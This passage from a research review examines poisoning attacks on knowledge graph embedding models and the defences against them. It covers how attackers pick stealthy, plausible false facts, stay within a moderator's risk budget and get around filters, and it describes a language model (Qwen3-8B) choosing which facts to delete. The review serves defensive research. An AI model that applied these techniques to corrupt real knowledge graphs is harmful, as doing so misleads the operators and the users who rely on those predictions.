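A target's own lead over false answers may be more useful for judging the vulnerability of a single prediction. In the experiments by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, correct answers with a narrow lead over a false one were much easier to dislodge than test facts in general, though part of the difference arises because the narrow-lead answers all started in first place. Neither of the 2026 studies tests this, because both calculate scores or margins for the facts they edit and not for the predictions that change. Measuring the lead and the redundancy of support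 for the same targets would show which better predicts their vulnerability.

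## How much an attacker must know, and how plausible the false facts can be

An attacker needs the model's scores to measure a target's lead over false answers, and the graph to count the facts that support the target. Every attack also requires a way to change the graph, which most studies assume the attacker has.

### Four levels of access

| What the attacker can read | What this presupposes about the system |
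|---|---|
| Vectors and gradients | The operator has published the trained model, or the attacker has inside access. |
| Scores | A service returns a number for any fact that a user submits. |
| The graph alone | The training facts are public, or the attacker has a copy. |
| The graph and its text | The entities also have names or descriptions that a language model can interpret. |

Researchers usually call attacks that use vectors or gradients white-box and the others black-box, but they apply the terms differently. Memariani and colleagues count the random corruption in Kapoor and colleagues' study as black-box because it needs only the graph. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists the same study among attacks that need access to the model, probably because it also tests noise added directly to the vectors.

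An attacker can choose effective edits without access to the operator's own vectors. In the experiments, researchers choose edits using the clean model and test them on a newly trained one, so the edits have to work on vectors the attacker has never seen. An attacker who has the graph and knows the operator's settings could train a private copy of the model and use it to choose edits. The copy would differ from the operator's model about as much as two runs with different seeds do. Betz and colleagues chose edits using mined rules instead of a model, and their edits worked about as well as those from methods with full access. Keeping the graph private would therefore hinder an attacker more than keeping the model private.

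Returned scores are useful to an attacker in the setting that Memariani and colleagues describe, where an operator periodically retrains a model on a graph that outsiders can edit and lets users query it. The attacker submits the training facts (272,115 for FB15k-237), sorts them by score, and corrupts some of them in a later update. The attacker needs only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference if the service converts them to values between 0 and 1. A service that returned only a ranked list for each query would not let the attacker compare facts from different queries. Memariani and colleagues took the scores from a model they had trained themselves, not from a real service.

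Attackers also differ in how much they can change the graph. If a program builds the graph from web pages, an outsider can publish a new page but usually can't remove a fact that other pages support. Deletions have done far more damage than additions in most of the experiments, so an attacker who can only add facts is much weaker than one would expect from the headline results.

### Attacking within a risk budget

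Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, allow only additions, because earlier research on ordinary graphs found deletions easy to detect. They assume that a moderator checks new facts with the embedding model itself. If the model gives a false fact f a plausibility s(f) between 0 and 1, then

risk of adding f = 1 − s(f).

The attacker tries to lower the target's score as far as possible while keeping the total risk of the added facts within a budget. In a second version, the budget limits the risk of the riskiest fact instead of the total.

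Their program, RATA, learns by trial and error which facts to add, a method called reinforcement learning:

1. It starts from the original graph and the full budget.
2. It adds one fact at a time. Three neural networks choose the subject, then the relation, then the object. On FB15k, this replaces a choice among 300 billion possible facts with three choices among about 31,000 options in total.
3. The round ends when the budget can't cover another fact, or after 50 facts.
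4. The program receives a reward of (1 − 1/T + ε) times the drop in the target's score, where T is the length of the round and ε is a small constant. Longer rounds earn more, which favours many inconspicuous facts over a few glaring ones.
5. It adjusts the three networks and begins again, for 100 rounds.

Because the reward comes only at the end, RATA can find combinations of facts that have a large effect together but little effect individually. Single-fact influence estimates miss these combinations. The reward depends on the target's score after the model has trained on the edited graph. Banerjee and colleagues call the attack black-box and assume that the attacker can query this score, but no public service would retrain its model after every round. In practice, the attacker would need the graph and a private copy of the model.

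The figures in the table are MRRs. The targets are 100 test facts drawn from the 500 that each model scored as most plausible. RATA's budget is a percentage of the older attacks' total risk. TransR is a model related to TransE that projects entities into a separate space for each relation.

| Model and graph | Clean | Zhang and colleagues | CRIAGE | RATA, 70% | RATA, 80% | RATA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
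| TransE, WN18 | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| TransR, WN18 | 0.44 | 0.30 | – | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| DistMult, WN18 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| TransE, FB15k | 0.33 | 0.27 | – | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| TransR, FB15k | 0.31 | 0.24 | – | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| DistMult, FB15k | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

RATA roughly matches the attack of Zhang and colleagues with 80% of the risk. It needs the full budget to come close to CRIAGE on WN18, and it never matches CRIAGE on FB15k. When the targets are facts that the model scored as implausible, RATA needs about 90% of the risk to match Zhang and colleagues. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the facts related to such a target are implausible too, so adding them is riskier. They don't compare any of the attacks with random additions, so part of each drop may not depend on which facts the attacker chose.

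A 20% cut in risk also does little to make the false facts plausible. Suppose the older attack's false facts had an average plausibility of 0.1, and so an average risk of 0.9. The same number of facts with 20% less total risk would have an average plausibility of 0.28, so the moderator's model would still rate them, on average, as more likely false than true.

CRIAGE's formula helps explain why RATA weakens as the budget shrinks. In that formula, an added fact pulls on the object's vector with a strength of 1 − φ, where φ is the probability the clean model assigns to the fact. If the moderator uses the same probability, this strength equals the fact's risk. An attacker who cuts the total risk by 20% therefore also cuts the total pull by 20%, apart from differences in the vectors' lengths, and can compensate only by finding facts that pull in a more useful direction. This reasoning applies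 to DistMult with a logistic loss, but not to TransE.

An embedding model is also a poor moderator. DistMult, for example, ignores a relation's direction, so adding (Account42, owns, Karl) would carry almost no risk under this definition, even though anyone who knows that accounts don't own people would reject it.

### Choosing edits with a language model

PLM-Attack, which Guangqian Yang and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model to take into account what the entities' names mean. According to Li and colleagues, it encodes the text of each fact with a pre-trained language model, adds information about the graph's structure from random walks, and selects the facts likely to affect the target most.

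Li and colleagues' own method, LLMAtKGE, uses a language model to reason in words about which change to make. To delete a fact, the method collects the training facts that share an entity with the target, and Llama 3.1 8B keeps the few whose text is closest in meaning to the target's. This model was further trained to judge whether facts from the graph are true, using information about each entity's wider neighbourhood. Qwen3-8B then receives the remaining facts as a multiple-choice question, picks one to delete and explains its choice. To add a fact, the method replaces an entity in an influential fact with a well-connected one from two or three steps away in the graph.

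The short list matters because Qwen3-8B handles long lists badly. Even with a short list, the model's output in one published trace switches back and forth between two candidates and ends with a statement of uncertainty.

Li and colleagues attacked four models on two graphs, with one edit per target. The targets were test facts that all four models ranked first. Each cell gives the MRR after deletions, then after additions.

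| Edit chosen by | DistMult, WN18RR | ComplEx, WN18RR | ConvE, WN18RR | TransE, WN18RR | DistMult, FB15k-237 | ComplEx, FB15k-237 | ConvE, FB15k-237 | TransE, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Influence function | 0.30 / 0.88 | 0.29 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.59 / 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
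| Mined rules | 0.29 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.74 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.29 / 0.94 | 0.31 / 0.93 | 0.20 / 0.90 | 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.74 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.21 / 0.92 | 0.21 / 0.91 | 0.14 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.65 |

On WN18RR, LLMAtKGE's deletions lower the MRR of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE by 0.06 to 0.10 more than PLM-Attack's. Its other results are mixed, although Li and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms the strongest baselines. Also on WN18RR, deletions chosen using mined rules damage TransE much more than LLMAtKGE's do, and additions chosen the same way damage DistMult and ComplEx more. On FB15k-237, PLM-Attack's deletions damage DistMult and ComplEx more than LLMAtKGE's, which damage DistMult hardly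 more than random deletions do. LLMAtKGE's best result on FB15k-237 is for additions against TransE, which leave the MRR at 0.65, compared with at least 0.73 for every other method.

Random deletions on FB15k-237 leave the MRR at 0.62 to 0.76, but Betz and colleagues measured more than 0.8 for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE after correcting the ranking filter. The faulty filter may therefore account for most of the apparent damage on FB15k-237 in these results.

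The table's MRR of 0.86 for the influence function attack on ConvE on WN18RR is also odd. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 0.22 for that attack and 0.87 for instance similarity, so the row may show instance similarity instead. If it does, the comparison lacks the strongest attack with full access to ConvE.

The language model's attacks are often simple. To attack the fact that "feverish" is a related form of "pyrexia", it deleted the reversed fact and explained that each direction reinforces the other. The worked example in its instructions also deletes a reversed fact, which may have helped. But without the example, the MRR on WN18RR rose by only 0.03 or 0.04 for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, so the language model can mostly find such facts on its own.

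The explanation also describes the graph rather than the victim model, which Qwen3-8B is never shown. It would be the same for any victim, but the attack lowers DistMult's MRR to 0.21 and TransE's only to 0.66, slightly below the 0.73 for random deletions.

Entity descriptions added little to the multiple-choice question, though they did help on WN18RR when the filtering model used them. When Li and colleagues added descriptions to the question without a worked example, DistMult's MRR after the attack rose from 0.24 to 0.32, so the attack was weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model had already learned WordNet's definitions in training. An attacker with a language model therefore brings in knowledge from outside the graph, even without any text from the operator.

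Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a more capable one might choose better. It couldn't do much more damage on WN18RR, where ConvE already ranks the right answer first for only 11% of queries after the attack. On FB15k-237, the main obstacle may be that several other facts support each prediction, and better choices wouldn't change that.

### What makes a false fact plausible

A moderator can test a new fact in three ways. The simplest is to check that both entities have types that suit the relation. For example, (Karl, owns, Dublin) fails because Karl is a bank customer, and bank customers don't own cities.

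The next test is whether the false fact is consistent with the rest of the schema, the graph's rules about which facts can be true together. If Karl already has a birthplace, a second birthplace has the right type but breaks the rule that each person has only one. The hardest test to pass is a fact check against an outside source. (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) has the right types and breaks no rule, so the bank can reject it only by finding out whether Bob knows Karl.

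Many additions in the benchmark studies would fail the type check. In one CRIAGE addition, a football club plays for a princess's daughter, and one composition attack used New York City as a gender. Bhardwaj and colleagues insert the least similar entity, which tends to be of a different type. Betz and colleagues insert an entity that never appears in that position with that relation. A moderator who rejected all such entities would catch every addition by Betz and colleagues, but would also reject some true facts in which an entity appears in that position with that relation for the first time.

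Memariani and colleagues describe their random replacements as "semantically mismatched" and leave more plausible edits to future work. They suggest adding false facts that the model scores highly.

Symmetry attacks are more likely to pass the type check, but this depends on the relation. The false fact (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) passes because affiliated_with can link two people. To promote (Karl, owns, Account17), however, a symmetry attack would add (Account17, owns, Karl), which the check rejects. Most relations in FB15k-237 link different kinds of entity, such as films and actors. In WN18RR, where symmetry attacks did the most damage, every entity is a word sense, so the type check rules out much less.

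### When plausibility weakens an attack and when it helps

Requiring false facts to be plausible weakens attacks that work by contradicting what the model has learned. Suppose TransE has learned to place Karl + owns near Account42, and that Account17 lies one unit from Karl + owns while Dublin lies ten units away. Adding the plausible fact (Karl, owns, Account17) contradicts the learned vectors much less than adding (Karl, owns, Dublin), so it changes them less.

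The requirement can help an attacker who wants to promote a false fact through a chain of other facts. *MaSS* (2023) describes an attack that adds a path of facts from which the model should infer the false one. According to *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2025), the attack first finds chains of relations that tend to imply the relation in the false fact. It then fills in entities whose types suit each relation, and searches for the path that raises the false fact's score most. It also tries to leave the model's other predictions unchanged, so that nobody notices a general decline.

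*MaSS* theorizes that, if the attacker can't see the victim model, success depends on how plausible the facts on the path are. This fits TransE's geometry, in which a chain of plausible facts makes its conclusion plausible. In experiments on six embedding models, the attack was effective without access to the models.

This result also bears on the failed composition attacks of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which tended to use implausible linking entities. If plausible paths do succeed, those failures reflect the choice of entity more than whether the models had learned composition. A good test would run the same composition attack twice, with the same targets and number of facts, allowing any linking entity in one run and only entities of the right types in the other.

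### From benchmarks to real graphs

Facts are easier to check in some parts of a graph than in others. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) tests an attack called ROAR on a system that searches a biomedical graph for new uses of existing drugs. The paper notes that facts about genes and diseases are public and verifiable, so false ones are more likely to be noticed, and it therefore restricts its false facts to another part of the graph. ROAR doesn't assume access to the system's model. According to Sharma and colleagues, the attacker trains a substitute on a similar graph and chooses false facts that work on the substitute.

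Public graphs already contain deliberate errors, and Memariani and colleagues cite studies of vandalism in graphs that anyone can edit. If vandals choose facts without regard to any model, random corruption is the closest experiment. When Memariani and colleagues corrupted a random 2% of the training facts, MRR fell by 0.1% to 6.2%, depending on the model and graph. Vandalism on that scale would do modest harm to average accuracy, though it could still change particular answers.

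An edit also has to last until the next training run. Suppose an operator copies a public graph every 30 days, and volunteers remove a false fact three days after it appears. If the fact is added on a random day, it has a one in ten chance of being in the next copy. The benchmark experiments assume that every edit survives.

They also involve far more edits than a real attacker with one target would need. Even 2% of WN18RR is about 1,700 facts. A moderator would probably notice so many false facts arriving together, but might well miss one or two. But an attacker who makes only one or two edits loses any help from the edits made for other targets. To measure what such an attacker could do, researchers would have to attack one target at a time and retrain the model for each.

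The original graphs behind the benchmarks also differ in who could have edited them. Single edits do the most damage on WN18RR, whose facts come from specialists, and much less damage on FB15k-237, whose facts come from volunteers.

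## What makes predictions harder to manipulate

If an operator can't keep every false fact out of a graph, they can try to train a model that tolerates a few. Researchers usually test such a defence by running an attack with and without it. If the attack does less damage with the defence, the defence helps against that attack, but another attack may still work. A guarantee is stronger because it rules out every attack that uses up to a given number of edits. Attacks therefore give a lower bound on how vulnerable a prediction is, and a guarantee gives an upper bound.

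A defence can also pass a test only because the attacker didn't know about it. If Karl knows that the bank discards implausible facts, he will add plausible ones. Sharma and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2024 and found only one defence designed against deliberate attacks on embedding models. The other methods in their survey deal with accidental errors, which are a much easier test. On WN18RR, for example, random deletions did little harm to ConvE, while deletions chosen by the gradient similarity method of Bhardwaj and colleagues ruined most of its predictions.

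### Filtering suspect facts

The most direct defence is to find false facts and remove them or give them less weight. *Does William Shakespeare REALLY Write Hamlet?* (Xie et al., 2018) multiplies each training fact's loss by a confidence score. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, one part of this score rises when the fact fits TransE's current vectors and falls when it doesn't. Another part is high if the two entities are also linked by paths that usually accompany the relation.

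An attacker who knew this could supply the path. If Karl adds only (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob), it may get a low confidence score. But if he also adds (Karl, owns, Account17), he and Bob share an account, which makes the false affiliation look better supported.

*Towards Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* filters the graph before training. A program keeps or rejects each fact and receives the reward

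average score of the facts kept + α × (facts kept / all facts).

Several embedding models supply the scores, and α sets how much the program gains by keeping more facts. So once the program has kept most of the graph, keeping one more fact raises the reward if its score is no more than about α below the average. In the earlier symmetry attack on DistMult, the added fact scored 2 and the target scored 2.5. If the average were also 2.5 and α were 1, the program would keep the false fact.

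The filter also removes true facts that score badly, a drawback the survey mentions. This could be harmful in sparse graphs. On WN18RR and NELL-995, the facts that did the most damage when corrupted often had scores in the lower half, so discarding low-scoring facts may cause some of the damage an attacker would. A filter also can't restore deleted facts, and deletions did more damage than additions in most experiments.

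In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues give their attacker a small budget so that fact-checking and noise-detection tools are less likely to notice the edits. However, they train the victim models on the corrupted graph without running such tools first, so their results don't show what the tools would catch. RATA is the closest thing to a test against an informed attacker. It limits how implausible its additions look to a moderator, and it still matched an older attack.

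### Soft labels

Ordinary training labels every fact in the graph as certainly true (1) and every generated alternative as certainly false (0). Label smoothing changes these labels to, for example, 0.95 and 0.05, so training no longer pushes the model to assign a probability of 1 to a fact that may be wrong. Label relaxation accepts any label within a range near the original.

*Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Memariani, Röder and colleagues, 2025) compared seven variants of these methods against hard labels. Some variants adapt during training and smooth more when the model seems to be getting overconfident. The study's 8,760 runs covered six models, including DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE, and five graphs, with random noise at ratios from 0 to 0.64.

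At least one soft-label variant was significantly better than hard labels in 41 of 48 groups of results. Plain label relaxation and one of its adaptive versions don't appear among the significant winners. Testing seven variants raises the odds of a significant result by chance, but at the usual 5% threshold this should happen in at most 35% of groups, or about 17 of the 48. Soft labels therefore seem to help in most of these settings.

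It is less clear whether they make a model more robust. The noise levels include zero, and smoothing is a common way to reduce overfitting even on clean data. A model could become more accurate at every noise level and still lose just as much accuracy as the noise increases.

The loss function shows what smoothing does to a false fact. Under binary cross-entropy, a training fact pulls its own score upwards with a strength of

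label − σ(score).

Changing the label from 1 to 0.95 reduces the pull of a false fact that scores −2 by only 6%, from 0.88 to 0.83. For a false fact that scores 2, like the one in the symmetry attack, the pull falls by 42%, from 0.12 to 0.07. Smoothing therefore weakens plausible false facts by a larger proportion. But it weakens true facts with the same score equally, and those true facts help hold Karl's vector in place, so smoothing could make an attack either less or more effective. The experiments used only random noise, so they can't show which.

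### Adversarial training

In image recognition, adversarial training means altering images to fool the model, then training the model on those images with the correct labels. Poisoning happens before training, so the closest equivalent would be to train on the most harmful edited version of the graph. Finding that version would require retraining the model a great many times.

The survey covers one defence against attackers, *Defense Against Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023). According to Sharma and colleagues, one neural network generates false facts, another learns to distinguish them from true ones, and the embedding model trains on the generated facts as difficult false examples.

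The model learns to reject these generated facts because training labels them as false, whereas an attacker's additions enter the graph labelled as true. The practice may still help indirectly, because if it widens the gap between a correct answer's score and those of its strongest competitors, an attacker has to change the scores more.

The defence also trains models on different parts of the graph around a target and compares their predictions to find malicious facts, since a false fact should affect only the models trained on it. But a true fact that is the only support for a prediction, such as a reversed fact in WN18RR, should also affect only those models. The survey gives no figures for this defence and doesn't describe a test against an attacker who knows of it.

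### Ensembles

Zhu and colleagues use an ensemble, in which models trained with different seeds vote on the answer. This can reduce disagreements between retrainings. But the models all train on the same graph, so a false fact in it is in the training data of every model. Combining different scoring functions may not help much either, since the same deletions can harm models as different as DistMult and RotatE.

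Training each model on a different part of the graph is more promising, because a false fact then reaches only some of the models. *Adaptive Knowledge Subgraph Ensemble for Robust and Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) samples the parts by random walks and gives more weight to models that are less uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that this ensemble did significantly better than single models when the graph contained injected noise, but they expect ensembles to have a limited effect against attackers.

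The weighting is a possible weakness. A model trained on strong false support for Bob may assign high confidence to its answer, and the ensemble would then give it more weight than the models trained without the false fact.

### Guarantees for vectors

Two recent works go beyond testing and calculate guarantees. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, do this for changes to the learned vectors. They add random noise to a query's entity vector 1,000 times and count how often the model still gives the right answer. From this they derive a lower bound q on the probability of a right answer, with 99.9% confidence. If q is above one half, the noisy model's most common answer stays the same for any shift of the vector shorter than

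radius = noise level × Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For q = 0.92, the radius is about 1.4 times the noise level.

Their defence trains the model to predict the noise added to its vectors. It raised the MRR of TuckER, a relative of DistMult, from 0.141 to 0.286 on FB15k-237 under the stronger of two noise levels. The certified results hardly changed, as the share of test queries with a correct answer and a positive radius stayed at 25.3% for TuckER and rose from 26.3% to 26.6% for a second model, HousE.

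Neither result bounds the effect of editing the graph. When the model retrains, one added fact can shift many vectors, including relation vectors, by an unknown distance. Turning this radius into a guarantee against poisoning would also require proving how far an edit can move the vectors.

### Voting over random subgraphs

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, proposes a guarantee for the graph itself:

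1. Make 100 copies of the training graph. In each copy, every fact independently has a probability p of staying.
2. Train one model on each copy.
3. For a query such as (Karl, affiliated_with, ?), let the models vote, and return the entity with the most votes.

If Joe's share of the votes is v, more than one half, Guo's theorem states that no attacker can change the answer with up to

log(v / (1 − v)) / (2 × |log(1 − p)|)

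edits, rounded down. For v = 0.92 and p = 0.7, this gives 1.01, so the prediction should survive any single edit.

A calculation contradicts this. Suppose Karl adds one false fact. It is absent from 30% of the copies, and those copies look exactly like copies of the original graph, so 92% of their models still vote for Joe. The models trained on the other 70% could give any answer, so Joe is guaranteed only 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.276 of the votes, well short of a majority. If the embedding model answered Bob whenever it saw the false fact, Bob would win with at least 70% of the votes. The theorem is supposed to hold for any embedding model and any edit, so this counterexample refutes it.

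The guarantee does hold for one deletion. The deleted fact was in 70% of the original copies. Even if every model trained on those copies voted for Joe, they contributed at most 0.7 to his share of 0.92. At least 0.22 came from the 30% of copies without the fact, so Joe's share among those copies was at least 0.22 / 0.3, or 0.73. After the deletion, no copy contains the fact, so his share across all copies is also at least 0.73.

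Lowering p makes additions manageable, because fewer copies contain the false fact:

| Probability of keeping a fact | Joe's share after one addition | After one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | at least 0.276 | at least 0.73 |
| 0.3 | at least 0.644 | at least 0.89 |

With p = 0.3, Joe keeps his majority after any single addition or deletion if he starts with the same 92%. Two additions lower his guaranteed share to 0.7² × 0.92, or 0.45, although Guo's formula would allow three edits. In general, one addition is safe only if (1 − p) × v exceeds one half, which requires p below 0.5. Guo recommends values of p between 0.7 and 0.9, at which even a unanimous vote isn't guaranteed to survive one added fact.

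The proof seems to go wrong in moving from continuous noise to whole edits. The paper derives a radius for continuous noise, then states that this "simplifies to" the formula for graphs without showing how. The paper also says that the defence tolerates 5 to 15 edits, but by the theorem's formula this would require a vote share above 0.99999 at p = 0.7.

The calculation assumes that each model votes for one answer, but in Guo's version each model votes for all ten of its top-ranked entities. Joe could then appear in 64% of the lists and still lose to Bob, who appears in 90%. The vote share from 100 copies is also only an estimate. If 92 models vote for Joe, his true share could plausibly be as low as 0.85. At p = 0.3, that would still leave him with a share of 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.60, after one addition.

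### How the vote performed against attacks

A defence without a valid guarantee may still work. Guo ran the path-based attack MaSS against three models and also tried an adapted attack that concentrates its edits on entities with many facts. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | TransE | RotatE | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, MaSS | 92.3% | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| Voting, MaSS | 8.7% | 6.2% | 9.1% |
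| Voting, adapted attack with 50 edits | 14.3% | 11.8% | 15.2% |

Guo takes the last row as confirmation of the theorem's guarantee, but that row involves 50 edits and the guarantee covers only one. Under the theorem's formula, a typical RotatE prediction, with an average vote share of 0.71, has no guarantee.

The large improvement against MaSS may occur because MaSS needs a whole path of false facts. With p = 0.7, both facts of a two-step path survive in only 49% of the copies, so most of the models are never trained on the complete path. An attacker who knew this could add a second path through a different entity, so that at least one complete path would survive in about 74% of the copies. The adapted attack instead concentrates edits on well-connected entities, so it doesn't rule out that adding a second path would succeed.

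### The cost in accuracy

Training 100 models took 18 hours on one A100 graphics processor, but the loss of training facts is a more serious drawback. With p = 0.3, each model trains on about 26,000 of WN18RR's 86,835 facts. An entity that appears in four training facts, about the average for this graph, keeps 1.2 of them on average, and in 24% of the copies it has none. Removing a random 10% of the facts lowered DistMult's MRR on this graph by about a tenth. Here each model loses 70% of the facts, although voting may recover some of the accuracy. Guo doesn't report accuracy at p = 0.3.

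The loss would be greatest for predictions that rest on one fact. If only (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) supports the answer Joe, just 30% of the copies contain that fact, so Joe can't be expected to win a majority. If any one of n independent facts would be enough, the share of copies with at least one of them is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That share is 51% for two facts, and reaching the 92% in the calculation above takes about seven. With p = 0.7, two facts already give 91%. Lowering p therefore strengthens the guarantee for a given vote share but makes high vote shares much rarer.

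A prediction that depends on a single fact changes when that fact is deleted, so no method can truthfully guarantee it against one deletion. Such a guarantee can only cover answers that have redundant support or that the model would give anyway.

### Resisting a pattern and learning from it

Relation patterns pose the same problem for additions. The symmetry that lets a model infer Karl's link to Joe from the reversed fact also lets Karl promote Bob by adding a false reversed fact. The model cannot distinguish the false fact from the true one using the two reversed facts alone.

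A model could avoid such attacks by ignoring patterns. For example, it could answer every affiliated_with query with the relation's most frequent object. If that entity occurs 300 times as the object and the next one 200 times, an attacker who can only add facts needs more than 100 to change the answer. Symmetry, inversion and composition attacks would give no extra advantage, but the model would predict the same associate for every customer of the bank.

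Nayyeri, Vahdati and colleagues look for a compromise in *Pattern-Aware and Noise-Resilient Embedding Models*. They show how false facts spread along patterns in a small graph of students, research groups and group leaders. The model correctly rejected the false facts but was wrong about other facts that patterns connected to them. Their loss function, UNITE, gives each fact its own adjustable measure of uncertainty, so the model doesn't have to fit a fact that conflicts with the rest. In this example, UNITE reduced the spread of errors more than two standard losses did.

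One example from the UNITE paper also shows how this flexibility could help an attacker. Suppose the graph contains (S, colleagueOf, O), and training generates (O, colleagueOf, S) as a false alternative. Symmetry implies that the generated fact is true, so UNITE treats the false label as uncertain and lets the model follow the pattern, which is right for real colleagues. But suppose Karl adds (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl), and training generates (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) as a false alternative. Here the false label is correct and the pattern is misleading, so UNITE could leave the model free to accept the decoy that Karl wants to promote.

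Another compromise is to require more evidence before applying a pattern. A model that needed two independent groundings would resist any single false one, but it would also miss true facts that have only one. On WN18RR, where a single reversed fact often supports the answer, this could remove many of the model's correct predictions. Voting with a low p imposes a similar requirement more gradually.

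Comparisons between defences therefore need to count the correct answers that remain, as well as the damage. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 queries correctly and an attack reduces that to 30, while a more cautious model answers 20 correctly and loses none. The cautious model is more robust by any measure of relative loss, but the other would still give the bank ten more correct answers under attack.
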